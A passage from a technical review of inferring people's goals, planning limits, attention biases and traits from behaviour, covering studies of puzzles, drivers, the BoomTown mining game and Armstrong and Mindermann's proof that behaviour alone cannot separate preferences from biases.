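The observer in these experiments assumes a particular planner. In their earlier study, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested what happens when that assumption is wrong. They gave the same observer, without confused goals or slips, behaviour from other sources. The table shows how often the true goal had the highest probability three quarters of the way through. Guessing would score 0.33 in the gem puzzle and 0.20 in the block puzzle.

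| Source of the behaviour | Gem puzzle | Block puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| The planner that the observer assumes | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| A planner that gives up sooner (q = 0.8, not 0.95) | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| A planner with a different rough estimate h | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| An optimal planner | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Five people | 0.79 | 0.73 |

The results for people are encouraging, although the sample was only five volunteers. A wrong assumption can even accompany higher accuracy. In the gem puzzle, the actors with a different h measured distance along the actual corridors, while the observer assumed that they ignored walls. They behaved more efficiently than the observer expected, which made their goals easier to infer. The 0.43 comes from actors who judged their progress only by how many parts of the goal were in place, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute part of the loss to these actors' erratic behaviour.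 Separating the effect of the wrong assumption from the difficulty of the behaviour would require testing an observer with the right assumption on the same actors.

### Inferring how far ahead someone plans

A designer may want to know the planning limit itself, for example to decide how much help a person needs. In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) investigated which tasks reveal this limit. Their simulated actors chose a path through a branching tree and could pay to uncover the rewards along the way. Each actor looked one, two or three steps ahead, and the observer considered these three horizons equally likely at the start.

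In a tree with two levels, the three kinds of actor behaved almost identically, so the posterior stayed at the prior and the observer's best guess was right a third of the time, which is chance level. With six levels, it was right 72 per cent of the time. The same trait can be unidentifiable in one task and fairly easy to infer in another, even when the observer's model is exactly right.

When Dubey and colleagues also varied the actor's working memory, giving six combinations of planning horizon and memory, the two-level tree appeared to identify one combination perfectly, the shortest horizon with the smaller memory. However, the posterior there was flat, and overall accuracy was one in six. They take the perfect score to show that small tasks suffice for simple strategies, but an observer that always named this combination would get the same score and the same overall accuracy without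 learning anything.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) modelled the behaviour of 52 people who guided a pedestrian across simulated roads and 47 who drove on a simulated highway. Their model learns one reward function and several planners, each of which adds up rewards over a different number of steps. It then learns which mixture of planners best predicts people's actions in each situation. On new episodes, its top prediction matched the person's next action 65 per cent of the time in the pedestrian task and 72 per cent in the driving task, compared with 55 and 63 per cent for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. A network trained only to copy people's actions was more accurate, at 69 and 79 per cent, but it does not estimate anyone's foresight.

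Those estimates are less well supported than the predictions. Kim and colleagues measured how much each driver's planning depth changed near another car, and found that this change correlated with self-reported impulsiveness (0.42, after controlling for the driver's score). But the measure reproduced poorly when they retrained the model from a different random start, with reliability between 0.17 and 0.28. They also chose which depths the model could infer, from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds on the highway, so it cannot correctly identify a driver who thinks one second ahead. They call the inferred depth a proxy and suggest testing it by changing people's foresight directly, for instance with time pressure.

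### Learning part of the prior

All these observers approach each actor with priors that a designer fixed. But someone who has watched a person before should already expect certain things of them. A *hierarchical prior* represents these expectations by making the prior for each new episode depend on the actor's lasting traits, which the observer learns from earlier episodes.

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) presents such a model for a test that Gandhi and colleagues based on infant studies. Each item shows eight short scenes in which an actor moves towards objects, then a ninth that either fits the earlier behaviour or does not. The model must rate the fitting version as more plausible.

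It gives each actor two traits. One is a set of probabilities for choosing each object, and the other is efficiency, the softmax parameter β. Before the first scene, all sets of choice probabilities are equally likely. Suppose there are a blue and a red object, and the actor has gone to the blue one in every one of n scenes. The probability of blue in the next scene is then

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

The probability starts at a half, rises to two thirds after one scene and reaches 0.9 after eight. That 0.9, learned from the actor's own behaviour, is the prior for the ninth scene. The probability returns to a half for a new actor, because preferences belong to individuals. The observer learns about efficiency in the same way, and stops expecting direct routes after eight scenes of aimless wandering.

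The table compares the model with three neural networks from the original benchmark paper. Two learned to imitate actions and the third to predict video. The scores are the percentage of pairs in which the fitting scene got the higher rating, so guessing gives 50.

| Task | Hierarchical model | Imitation network 1 | Imitation network 2 | Video network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors move efficiently | 96.0 | 88.8 | 82.5 | 83.1 |
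| Actors keep their preferences | 99.7 | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 |
| Preferences differ between actors | 99.2 | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 |
| Actors choose goals they can reach | 99.7 | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 |
| Actors remove obstacles first | 98.5 | 67.0 | 77.9 | 79.9 |

The gap was widest for preferences, where the networks performed at or below chance. The networks were slightly ahead on a few subtasks, including one about how long an actor takes to arrive.

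Much of this success comes from what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues specified by hand. They built in the assumptions that actors have goals, that goals are objects, and that preferences stay with the actor. They turned the continuous scenes into a grid, gave the model the positions of things instead of images, and limited efficiency to five values. To convert the model's surprise scores into plausibility ratings, they also tuned a small classifier on 220 artificial episodes, because the benchmark's training data contain no implausible ones.

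The designer also chooses the top level of the prior. A designer who thought strong preferences were rare could start as though the observer had already seen the actor choose each object four times. Eight blue choices would then raise the probability of blue to 0.72 instead of 0.9. More scenes would shrink this difference, just as repeated walks removed the disagreement about slips in the café example. But a hierarchical observer who learned to expect the friend at the far café would still have to rely on the prior alone to infer why the friend goes there.

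### Planning over part of the scene

An actor with a small search budget still sees the whole maze. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, argued that people also simplify a problem before they solve it. They plan over a *construal*, a picture of the scene that contains only some of its objects. Its value is

value of a construal = how well its plan works in the real scene − number of objects in it

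Suppose a driver wants to overtake a car, while another car is in the passing lane and a third is parked by the road. Leaving the car in the passing lane out of the construal could cause a crash, but leaving out the parked car saves the driver some effort without changing the plan. The best construal therefore includes only the car being overtaken and the car in the passing lane.

Ho and colleagues tested the idea with 161 people, who each steered a dot through twelve seven-obstacle mazes. Afterwards, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle, and they gave higher ratings to those the model predicted they would include.

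Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, turned this theory into a method for observers. They added habits of attention, which may not suit the situation. A driver from North Dakota may look out for ice everywhere, while one from southern California ignores it. Each habit has a weight λ, and the driver picks a construal C with probability

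P(C) ∝ exp(value(C) + λ₁φ₁(C) + λ₂φ₂(C) + …)

where each φ measures a feature of the construal, such as the number of ice patches in it. A positive weight draws attention to ice and a negative one leads the driver to overlook it. The driver makes the best plan for the chosen construal and follows it in the real world, ice included.

Suppose that noticing an ice patch improves the expected result by 8 points, for a net gain of 7 after a penalty of 1 for the extra object. With λ = 0, the driver notices the ice with a probability of 0.999. With λ = −10, the net gain plus λ is −3, and the probability falls to 0.05. Now suppose that noticing a parked car is worth 90 points, because the driver would otherwise hit it. The driver then practically always notices the car, whether λ is −50 or 50, so an observer cannot distinguish these two values using trajectories from this scene.

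Banerjee and colleagues found this pattern in a small grid world with ice, traffic cones and parked cars. They simulated 1,000 drivers with weights between −50 and 50, then estimated the weights from 125 trajectories per driver. They recovered the weights for ice and cones well, but had difficulty recovering the weight for parked cars. A bias towards ignoring parked cars would be the most dangerous of the three, and it is hard to detect because the danger makes drivers pay attention.

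They also asked whether unusual rewards could explain the driving instead of limited attention. They simulated a driver who tends to overlook ice, then fitted a standard inverse reinforcement learning model that could add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust the driver's randomness and discounting. The original driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, but the fitted one crossed mainly the first, behaved more erratically and sometimes missed the goal. This counts against the particular bonuses they allowed. A more flexible reward function might have reproduced the driving better, but it would still have represented a failure to notice ice as a preference for it.

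### A recovery test on recorded roads

For a more realistic test, Banerjee and colleagues took ten scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains recordings of real traffic. The scenes involved a lot of interaction, such as merging onto a highway, where overlooking a vehicle can lead to a crash. A neural network trained to drive in a simulator replaced one driver, and the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. To produce limited attention, Banerjee and colleagues hid every vehicle but one from the network.

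Three heuristics influenced which vehicle the driver saw, based on how far the vehicle lay from the driver's heading, how much the two headings differed, and whether the vehicle was getting closer. Banerjee and colleagues drew 215 settings of the three heuristics' weights. For each setting, they sampled eight construals in each of the ten scenes, which gave 80 trajectories of nine seconds, or 12 minutes of driving. They then searched for the weights that made these trajectories most probable, a procedure called *maximum-likelihood estimation*.

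The estimates followed the true weights closely. In a further test with 1.5 to 75 minutes of driving, the error levelled off at about 12 minutes.

This is a test of parameter recovery, which researchers have also run on the traits of game players. The roads and surrounding traffic came from recordings, but Banerjee and colleagues used their own model to simulate the driving they analysed. The test shows that the weights can be inferred from behaviour if drivers work as the model assumes. It does not show whether human drivers do, or whether 12 minutes would be enough for a person on an ordinary road, where overlooking a car often has no consequences. Banerjee and colleagues name validation on human behaviour as an important next step.

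Evidence from mazes gives some reason to expect problems with the driving model, in which the driver picks a construal at the start and keeps it. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, point out that finding the best construal exactly requires considering the full scene, which is more work than attending to everything. They propose that people imagine moving along a path and add an obstacle to their construal only when they are about to run into it. They compared the two theories on Ho and colleagues' data. In two experiments where people had to uncover obstacles with the mouse, the new model's predictions had correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 with how often people uncovered each one. The correlations were 0.65 and 0.74 for the best version of the older theory, which already lets construals change during planning. The two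 theories predicted people's memory for obstacles almost equally well.

Attention also spreads to things that do not matter. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026) found that people were more aware of an obstacle if they were aware of its nearest neighbours, even after allowing for how useful the obstacle was for planning. The strength of this effect varied considerably between people. If the same is true of drivers, Banerjee and colleagues' method could wrongly infer that someone habitually watches parked cars when they noticed one only because it was next to a busy junction.

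### Assumptions without a prior over λ

Unlike the hierarchical model for the infant test, this method has no prior over the traits it infers. Maximum likelihood gives the same answer as the peak of a posterior whose prior was flat over the range searched. The assumptions are elsewhere, mostly in the likelihood. To calculate it, Banerjee and colleagues consider every construal the driver might have had:

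P(trajectory | λ) = sum over C of P(trajectory | C) × P(C | λ)

The second factor is itself a prior over what the driver attends to. When all the weights are zero, drivers in the model mostly notice what is worth noticing. The weights describe departures from this standard, so their meaning depends on whether the designer has the standard right. The designer also decides which heuristics the model includes. It has no weight for a habit of watching for red cars, for example, or for children.

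The rewards matter most, because the method takes them as known. Suppose a driver minds slipping half as much as the designer thinks, so that noticing the ice is worth 4 points instead of 8. With λ = −6, this driver overlooks the ice as often as a driver with the assumed rewards and λ = −10, since 4 − 1 − 6 and 8 − 1 − 10 both equal −3. The designer would report a strong habit of ignoring ice, even though the driver overlooks it partly because they mind slipping less than assumed. Banerjee and colleagues suggest inferring rewards and attention together in future work. The model would then represent this uncertainty better, but both explanations could still fit the same behaviour.

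Adding a prior over λ would not remove this ambiguity either, but it would help with weights that the data barely constrain. In the parked-car example, every λ from −50 to 50 predicts the same driving. Maximum likelihood still returns a single number, which a designer could mistake for a measurement. A posterior would remain as wide as the prior, so the designer could see that the trajectories contained no information about that habit.

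## Players' traits in the game BoomTown

In a model with several parameters, data can narrow the posterior for a trait without revealing the trait's true value, which can make a lack of information about the trait harder to notice. The published tables from a study of the computer game BoomTown contain a clear example.

Gallup, a polling and analytics company, developed BoomTown, a game in which players dig for gold. In *Can we infer player behavior tendencies from a player's decision-making data?*, Shergadwala, Teng and Seif El-Nasr (2021) asked whether a model could infer from a player's moves how much the player minds digging through rock. They distinguished *rock-averse* players, who look for gold in open ground to avoid digging through rock, from *rock-agnostic* players, who head for large gold deposits whatever surrounds them.

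### Two decisions in a mining game

The map is made of tiles. Players walk on road tiles and use tools to destroy rock and gold tiles, which then become road. They cannot destroy obstacle tiles. They try to collect as much gold as possible before time runs out.

The model covers two decisions. The player first decides whether to move on or stay and mine. The probability of moving is

P(move) = 1 / (1 + exp(w₁(G − δ₁) − w₂(R − δ₂)))

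where G is the number of gold nuggets nearby and R is the number of rocks. This is the softmax rule for two options. More gold makes the player more likely to stay, and more rock makes the player more likely to leave. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how strongly gold and rock affect the decision. The thresholds δ₁ and δ₂ are supposed to represent how much gold or rock it takes to register with the player.

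The simulated rock-averse player has weights of 0.95 for gold and 0.80 for rock, and thresholds of 50 nuggets and 20 rocks. With 20 rocks nearby, this player is equally likely to stay or move at 50 nuggets. The probability of moving is 0.87 at 48 nuggets and 0.13 at 52. The rock-agnostic player has weights of 0.90 for gold and 0.30 for rock, and thresholds of 20 nuggets and 60 rocks. With 20 rocks nearby, it would be equally likely to stay or move at about seven nuggets. The rock-agnostic player still responds to rocks, but less strongly. One more nugget offsets three extra rocks for this player, compared with about two and a half more nuggets for the rock-averse player.

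A player who moves then chooses between north, south, east and west:

P(direction) ∝ exp((w₁/w₃) × gold / distance to gold − (w₂/w₄) × rock / distance to rock)

The amounts and average distances are those in the given direction, and a direction that an obstacle blocks has probability zero. The two new weights, w₃ and w₄, adjust for distance. The thresholds play no part in this decision. (The published formula has a plus sign before the rock term, which would draw players towards rock. The text says that players avoid it, so a minus sign is presumably what Shergadwala and colleagues intended.)

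In the model, the player knows the rules perfectly, sees the whole map and reacts only to the present situation. This player doesn't search for a plan, unlike the puzzle solvers with limited search budgets. The model also leaves out teammates, although BoomTown has a multiplayer mode.

### Recovering the weights

Shergadwala and colleagues gave each weight a prior proportional to 1/w. This prior makes a weight between 0.1 and 0.2 as probable as one between 1 and 2, so it favours no particular scale. It also rules out negative weights, so the model cannot represent a player who enjoys blasting through rock. They gave each threshold a normal prior with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 25, based on the amounts of gold and rock in the game.

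They then simulated 5,000 decisions for each player. Each decision came from a separate, randomly generated situation, so they did not need to model how a player's moves change the map.

The posterior over the six parameters has no simple formula, so Shergadwala and colleagues used *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a method that visits each region of possible parameter settings in proportion to its posterior probability. Their version, the No-U-Turn Sampler, uses the slope of the posterior to choose its steps. They ran it twice for 10,000 iterations and discarded a burn-in of 2,000. The table compares the resulting averages with the true values, with standard deviations in brackets.

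| | Agnostic: true | Agnostic: estimate | Averse: true | Averse: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold weight w₁ | 0.90 | 0.84 (0.06) | 0.95 | 0.93 (0.08) |
| Rock weight w₂ | 0.30 | 0.28 (0.02) | 0.80 | 0.78 (0.06) |
| Gold threshold δ₁ | 20 | 19.5 (7.9) | 50 | 64.9 (16.3) |
| Rock threshold δ₂ | 60 | 59.2 (23.9) | 20 | 37.9 (19.2) |

The model recovered the rock weights well, which were supposed to distinguish the two types. The data can identify these weights because each has its own effect on behaviour. If two situations contain the same gold but different amounts of rock, the change in how often the player moves depends on w₂. The prior hardly matters after 5,000 decisions. A flat prior would have changed the estimate of 0.28 by well under 0.01.

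Comparing rock weights between players can still mislead a designer, because the formula has no separate β and the weights also depend on how consistently a player chooses. For example, a third player with weights of 0.36 for gold and 0.30 for rock would have the same rock weight as the agnostic player. But this player would care about rock relative to gold almost exactly as much as the averse player, and would make more random choices. The ratio w₂/w₁ is a better measure of aversion, and the model recovered it almost perfectly, at 0.33 for the agnostic player and 0.84 for the averse one.

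### Thresholds that no amount of play can separate

The thresholds are more puzzling. The estimates for the agnostic player are almost exactly right, while those for the averse player are both too high by 15 or more. Multiplying out the exponent in the move rule shows why. It becomes

w₁G − w₂R − (w₁δ₁ − w₂δ₂)

so the thresholds affect behaviour only through the single number w₁δ₁ − w₂δ₂. For the averse player, its true value is 0.95 × 50 − 0.80 × 20 = 31.5. The posterior means give 0.93 × 64.93 − 0.78 × 37.86, or about 30.9. The model has therefore recovered the combination well, even though it got both thresholds wrong. (This calculation and the ones that follow use the paper's tables, but the paper itself does not include them.)

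A pair of thresholds describes one mix of gold and rock at which the player is equally likely to stay or go, but there are many such mixes. For the averse player, they include 33 nuggets and no rocks, 50 nuggets and 20 rocks, 65 and 38, and 84 and 60. These mixes form a straight line on a graph of gold against rock. The line can be inferred from the player's behaviour, but any point on it would serve equally well as the pair of thresholds.

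More decisions or different maps would not make players' traits in BoomTown easier to infer, because the same combination of thresholds appears in the move rule in every situation. A gym-goer's rewards, by contrast, became easier to infer when the timing of the first visit changed.

The prior therefore determines the choice of a point on the line. Both thresholds have a prior mean of 50 and the same spread, so the posterior centres on the point on the line closest to (50, 50). The table shows the average of the threshold pairs on the correct line, calculated according to the prior and using the true weights.

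| | True value | Prior restricted to the line | Published posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averse: gold threshold | 50 | 64.8 (16.1) | 64.9 (16.3) |
| Averse: rock threshold | 20 | 37.6 (19.1) | 37.9 (19.2) |
| Agnostic: gold threshold | 20 | 20.0 (7.9) | 19.5 (7.9) |
| Agnostic: rock threshold | 60 | 60.0 (23.7) | 59.2 (23.9) |

The match is close for both players, including the standard deviations. Once the line is known, the prior alone determines the rest of the posterior. With a prior mean of 30 for both thresholds, the same 5,000 decisions would have produced estimates of about 47 and 16 for the averse player's thresholds. These happen to be closer to the true values, but a designer could not have known from the data to prefer them.

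The estimates for the agnostic player are accurate by coincidence. The player's line runs through 10 nuggets and 30 rocks, 20 and 60, and 30 and 90. The point on it closest to 50 and 50 is 20 and 60, which are the thresholds Shergadwala and colleagues chose for the simulation. If they had chosen 10 and 30, the player would have behaved the same way and the estimates would still have been about 20 and 60.

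The standard deviation of the agnostic player's gold threshold is also a misleading guide to how precisely the data measured that threshold, because it depends on the width of the prior. It is 7.9, less than a third of the prior's 25, because every point on the line has a gold threshold one third as large as the rock threshold. The rock threshold's standard deviation is about 24, almost as wide as the prior's. Doubling the prior's standard deviation would double those of both thresholds.

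The published intervals for all four thresholds still contain the true values, and Shergadwala and colleagues note that the thresholds are less certain than the weights. But a designer might misread the average of 65 as the amount of gold that satisfies the averse player. With no rock nearby, this player is equally likely to stay or go at 33 nuggets. Dividing the combination by the gold weight gives this number, 33.2 before rounding, for both the true values and the estimates. A designer could report it in place of the two thresholds.

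Another solution is to change the rule so that δ₁ and δ₂ act as real thresholds, with gold having no effect below δ₁ and rock having no effect until there are more than δ₂ rocks nearby. In the current formula, a rock-averse player reacts to the first rock as strongly as to the fiftieth. Under the new rule, the player's tendency to move would stay flat until the amount of rock reached δ₂, then begin to rise. The value of δ₂ could then be identified from the data, given enough decisions on both sides of it.

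### The published intervals for the distance weights

The two remaining weights, w₃ and w₄, appear only in the choice of direction. Shergadwala and colleagues report averages for them that are close to the true values, but those averages fall outside the accompanying intervals, which should contain 94 per cent of the posterior.

| | True value | Published average | Published interval | True ratio |
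|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agnostic: w₃ | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.71 to 1.06 | w₁/w₃ = 0.80 |
| Agnostic: w₄ | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.26 to 0.37 | w₂/w₄ = 0.30 |
| Averse: w₃ | 3.17 | 2.97 | 0.30 to 0.35 | w₁/w₃ = 0.30 |
| Averse: w₄ | 1.14 | 1.06 | 0.69 to 0.80 | w₂/w₄ = 0.70 |

An average of 2.97 and an interval from 0.30 to 0.35 cannot describe the same quantity. All four intervals fit the ratios in the last column (to two decimal places), and the direction rule depends on w₃ and w₄ only through these ratios. It is therefore likely that the intervals describe the ratios and the averages describe the weights. The published standard deviations support this, since they are about the right size for the intervals.

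If so, the direction choices identified the ratios, and the model needed the move decisions to get from the ratios to w₃ and w₄. This worked only because the model uses the same gold weight w₁ for both decisions. A human player might care a lot about gold when deciding whether to leave a spot and much less when deciding where to go. The model would then attribute the difference to distance and infer a high w₃ for someone who doesn't mind walking.

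### What a recovery test can show

Like the study with simulated drivers, the BoomTown study tests parameter recovery, which is whether the inference returns the trait values used to simulate the behaviour. *A drift-diffusion model of temporal generalization outperforms existing models*, a study of how people judge durations, describes this as a test of the model "under an ideal situation". The estimates of a model that fails this test would be unreliable even if people worked exactly as the model assumes.

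Passing shows much less, because the same assumptions are used to simulate the behaviour and to interpret it. *A tutorial on fitting joint models of M/EEG and behavior*, a guide to combining brain recordings with behaviour, says that recovery checks self-consistency "whether or not the model is reflective of reality". The plus sign in BoomTown's direction formula illustrates this. If the sign was also wrong in the code, the simulated rock-averse player would have walked towards rock, contrary to its label. The observer, using the same formula, would still have correctly recovered a high rock weight, and the test would have succeeded.

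A recovery test is also more informative when it covers many trait values. The study of duration judgements drew its simulated values from distributions fitted to real participants, with at least 150 data points per parameter. Shergadwala and colleagues simulated two players. If they had simulated several agnostic players whose thresholds lay on the same line, they would have got the same estimates for each player, which would have made the problem obvious.

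The two players were also easy to tell apart because they differed in their thresholds and distance weights as well as in how they felt about rock. With 20 rocks nearby, one would stay for seven nuggets, while the other wanted 50. Other traits can be much harder to distinguish. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), 83 people played a game with computer characters that had fixed preferences, such as selfish, competitive or utilitarian ones. A single choice rarely showed which type a character was, because different types often chose the same option.

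Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, advise researchers to also model competing explanations, and to put as much effort into fitting those models as into fitting their favourite. In their example, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines. In one model, people learn which machine pays better, in another they tend to repeat their earlier choices, and in a third they press buttons at random. The BoomTown study has no competing models of this kind. One could describe a player who keeps walking in the same direction out of habit, but the simulated data could not have contained such a habit, because each decision came from an unrelated situation.

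In *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026), Kostanian and Beklaryan found that a model that succeeded on simulated data did not have the same success on real data. In the model, students master topics through practice and lose that mastery through forgetting. When simulated students had rest periods and practised topics separately, the model recovered the forgetting rates to machine precision. On records of real students, the estimated rates had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the difficulty of the topics. However, the correlation remained when Kostanian and Beklaryan scrambled the order of the data, whereas an estimate that reflects forgetting should depend on the order.

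In their equations, mastery under steady practice settles at a/(a + f), where a is the effect of practice and f is the forgetting rate. If a is 0.3, raising f from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers mastery from 0.75 to 0.5. The model can therefore fit poor answers on a hard topic by raising the forgetting rate, even if students never forget anything. Kostanian and Beklaryan also replayed the real practice schedule with simulated students who forgot every topic at the same rate, and most of the correlation reappeared. BoomTown's rock weight could be wrong for a similar reason on real records, if it absorbs some other influence that tends to occur where there is rock.

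Precise estimates would not rule this out. *A cautionary tale of model misspecification and identifiability* (2025) describes fitting an oversimplified growth model to simulated cell populations. Every data set gave a well-determined growth rate, but the rate depended strongly on the starting conditions. A designer could check for a similar problem in BoomTown by estimating a player's weights separately on rocky and open maps. If the rock weight differed a lot between the two kinds of map, it would not be measuring a lasting trait.

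### Traits the model has no feature for

The model describes every player by their reactions to gold, rock, distance and obstacles. It has no parameters for other tendencies, such as following a teammate, preferring unexplored ground or saving explosives for later, so it cannot detect them. Tendencies unrelated to gold and rock still make the player look more random, which shrinks the weights, while related ones distort particular weights. For example, a player who doesn't mind rock but follows a teammate who avoids it will also end up in open ground, so the model will tend to infer that the follower is rock-averse.

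Even a correct rock weight does not explain why the player avoids rock. Shergadwala and colleagues assume that players know the game perfectly, so their model has to attribute avoidance to the player's preferences. But a beginner may avoid rock because they believe it is as indestructible as an obstacle tile. As in the café problem, a false belief can produce the same behaviour as a preference. A designer needs to know which is the cause, since the beginner needs a hint about the tools, while the rock-averse player may want a more open map. A mathematical proof extends this problem to goals and biases in general.

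More features would let the model represent more explanations, but features that usually occur together are hard to separate. Neural networks can learn a numerical description of a player from behaviour, though a designer then has to work out what the numbers mean.

### From bots to people

The main limitation, which Shergadwala and colleagues acknowledge, is that they tested the model only on synthetic data with no deviations from the decision strategy it assumes. They name a test on human players as future work. They also note that the model leaves out teammates and decisions such as which tools to use, and that turning its estimates into explanations a player could understand would take further research.

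The researchers already had records of people playing BoomTown, but no later published study appears to have tested the model on them. Seif El-Nasr and Teng's web page about the project, *simulated mining game*, describes how they rebuilt the game in Python and used bots to generate play records. Seif El-Nasr's CV (2026) lists no later paper with BoomTown in its title, although a paper that uses the game might not name it in the title.

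A study of a different game gives some idea of what such a test might find. In *Cognitive User Modeling for Adaptivity in Serious Games*, Streicher and Bauer (2024) used a Bayesian model to infer the mental effort, motivation and prior knowledge of 22 people playing a game that teaches image interpretation. The model's inputs included how long a player took, how many attempts they needed and how often they strayed from the expected path. Streicher and Bauer compared the model's inferences with the players' own ratings.

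Inferred effort correlated with the players' own ratings at 0.38 on the first level and 0.52 on the second. Streicher and Bauer found no significant correlation for motivation or prior knowledge. Yet the model reproduced the main features of all five kinds of behaviour it took as input. They also showed some players the model's inferences about them and others random but plausible values. The two groups did not differ significantly in how accurate they thought the results were. With so few players, the study could have missed a modest difference, and people's ratings of their own motivation are an imperfect standard. Still, it shows that a model can fit players' behaviour without matching their reports about themselves.

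Human records from BoomTown would be enough to test whether the model predicts players' moves, but not whether its rock weight measures aversion, because the records contain no independent measure of how players feel about rock. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of games research, makes the general point that predicting a move and inferring a preference require different ground truth. A designer could ask BoomTown players what they know about rock and whether they dislike digging through it. The designer could also give them a tool that clears rock instantly and explain how it works. Players who had avoided rock because it was slow to dig through, or because they thought it was indestructible, should then start going after the gold behind it, while those who were only following a teammate should keep following.

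## A proof that behaviour alone does not separate goals from biases

The observers described so far all began with a short list of faults that an actor might have. Evans and colleagues' walkers could be Naive or Sophisticated, the puzzle solvers could stop planning too early, and the BoomTown players' only possible fault was inconsistency. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer with no such list can learn from behaviour. They proved that behaviour alone does not restrict what the actor might want, even if the observer knows what the actor would do in every situation. They also argued that preferring simpler explanations, the usual remedy for ambiguity, doesn't work here.

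The problem had come up in a forum discussion two years earlier. Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, complained that inverse reinforcement learning used underspecified models of people. The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor replied that an observer might never learn the right combination of goals and irrationality from any amount of data. For example, people who act as if they like apples may like them, or may only act that way because they are irrational. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher in the discussion, describes an "easy goal inference problem" in a separate post. The observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considers even this version wide open.

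### One walk, opposite goals

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof uses four definitions. A *policy* π maps each situation to the action the actor takes. A *reward function* R gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. A *planner* p turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the actor's rationality and biases. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with a policy if the planner produces that policy when given that reward function, written p(R) = π.

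The friend's walk to the café illustrates this. There are two situations, being at the near café and being at the far one, and in each the friend can go in or walk on. Going in ends the trip, and so does walking on from the far café. The friend's policy is to walk on at the near café and go in at the far one. The table shows three possible reward functions.

| Situation and action | R | −R | Reward for following the policy |
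|---|---|---|---|
| Near café, go in | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Near café, walk on | −0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Far café, go in | 0.8 | −0.8 | 1 |
| Far café, walk on | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the friend has reward function R and a rational planner, which chooses the option with the highest total reward. Going into the near café is worth 0.2, while walking on and going into the far one is worth −0.1 + 0.8 = 0.7, so the friend walks to the far café.

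Now suppose the friend has the opposite tastes, −R, and an anti-rational planner, which always chooses the lowest total. Going into the near café is worth −0.2, walking past both is worth 0.1, and going into the far one is worth 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7. The far café has the lowest total, so this friend also goes there, which is the worst possible outcome for them.

Finally, suppose the friend has a planner that ignores rewards and always returns "walk on, then go in". This *indifferent* planner produces the same walk whether the reward is R, −R, or zero for everything.

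The indifferent planner is also enough to prove the general result. For any policy, there is a planner that returns that policy whatever the reward function is, so behaviour cannot rule out any reward function. It can rule out a planner only if no reward function would lead that planner to the observed policy. As with the two thresholds in BoomTown, the data constrain the combination of planner and reward function but do not identify either one.

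In Bayesian terms, every compatible pair gives the observed behaviour a likelihood of one, so the ratio between any two of them stays where the prior put it. The likelihood of the behaviour under a reward function alone is

P(π | R) = sum over p of P(π | R, p) × P(p)

and an observer cannot calculate it without P(p), a prior over planners.

### The cost of guessing wrong

The ambiguity matters to an assistant who chooses a café on the friend's behalf, but not to someone who only wants to predict the friend's next walk. The *regret* of a choice is how much less reward it gives than the best available choice, according to the true reward function.

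| Where the assistant takes the friend | Regret if R is true | Regret if −R is true |
|---|---|---|
| Far café | 0 | 0.8 |
| Near café | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Past both cafés | 0.8 | 0 |

The two regrets in each row add up to 0.8, the gap between the best and worst outcomes under R, so one of them is at least 0.4 whatever the assistant does. An earlier version of the paper, *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2017), proves the general case in the same way, using the reward function with the largest gap between its best and worst policies. For any policy the assistant might follow, its regret under some compatible reward function is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

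Everitt and colleagues had already proved this bound in 2017 for an agent that sees a corrupted version of its reward. One of the three NeurIPS reviewers of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper thought that extending the earlier theorem to human preferences took little work, and recommended putting more emphasis on the result about simplicity.

The bound also describes only the worst case. If the assistant gives −R a probability of 0.01 and R the rest, taking the friend to the far café has an expected regret of 0.008, but the assistant cannot derive those probabilities from the friend's behaviour alone.

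### Why a preference for simplicity is not enough

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well. In a post called *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could favour Einstein's theory over this one, but physicists would use Occam's razor to reject the angels as a needless complication. Choosing the angels would do little harm in physics, because both theories make the same predictions. An assistant who chose −R would also predict the friend's walks correctly, but would steer the friend away from both cafés.

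To apply the razor, Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of an object. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a list of a million coin flips almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the list will reproduce it. A *simplicity prior* gives less probability to hypotheses that need longer programs. In a common version, each extra bit of program length halves the probability.

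Armstrong and Mindermann then looked at three pairs that are compatible with any policy but tell the observer nothing useful:

- the indifferent planner with a reward of zero for everything;
- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy prescribes (the last column of the first table);
- an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function.

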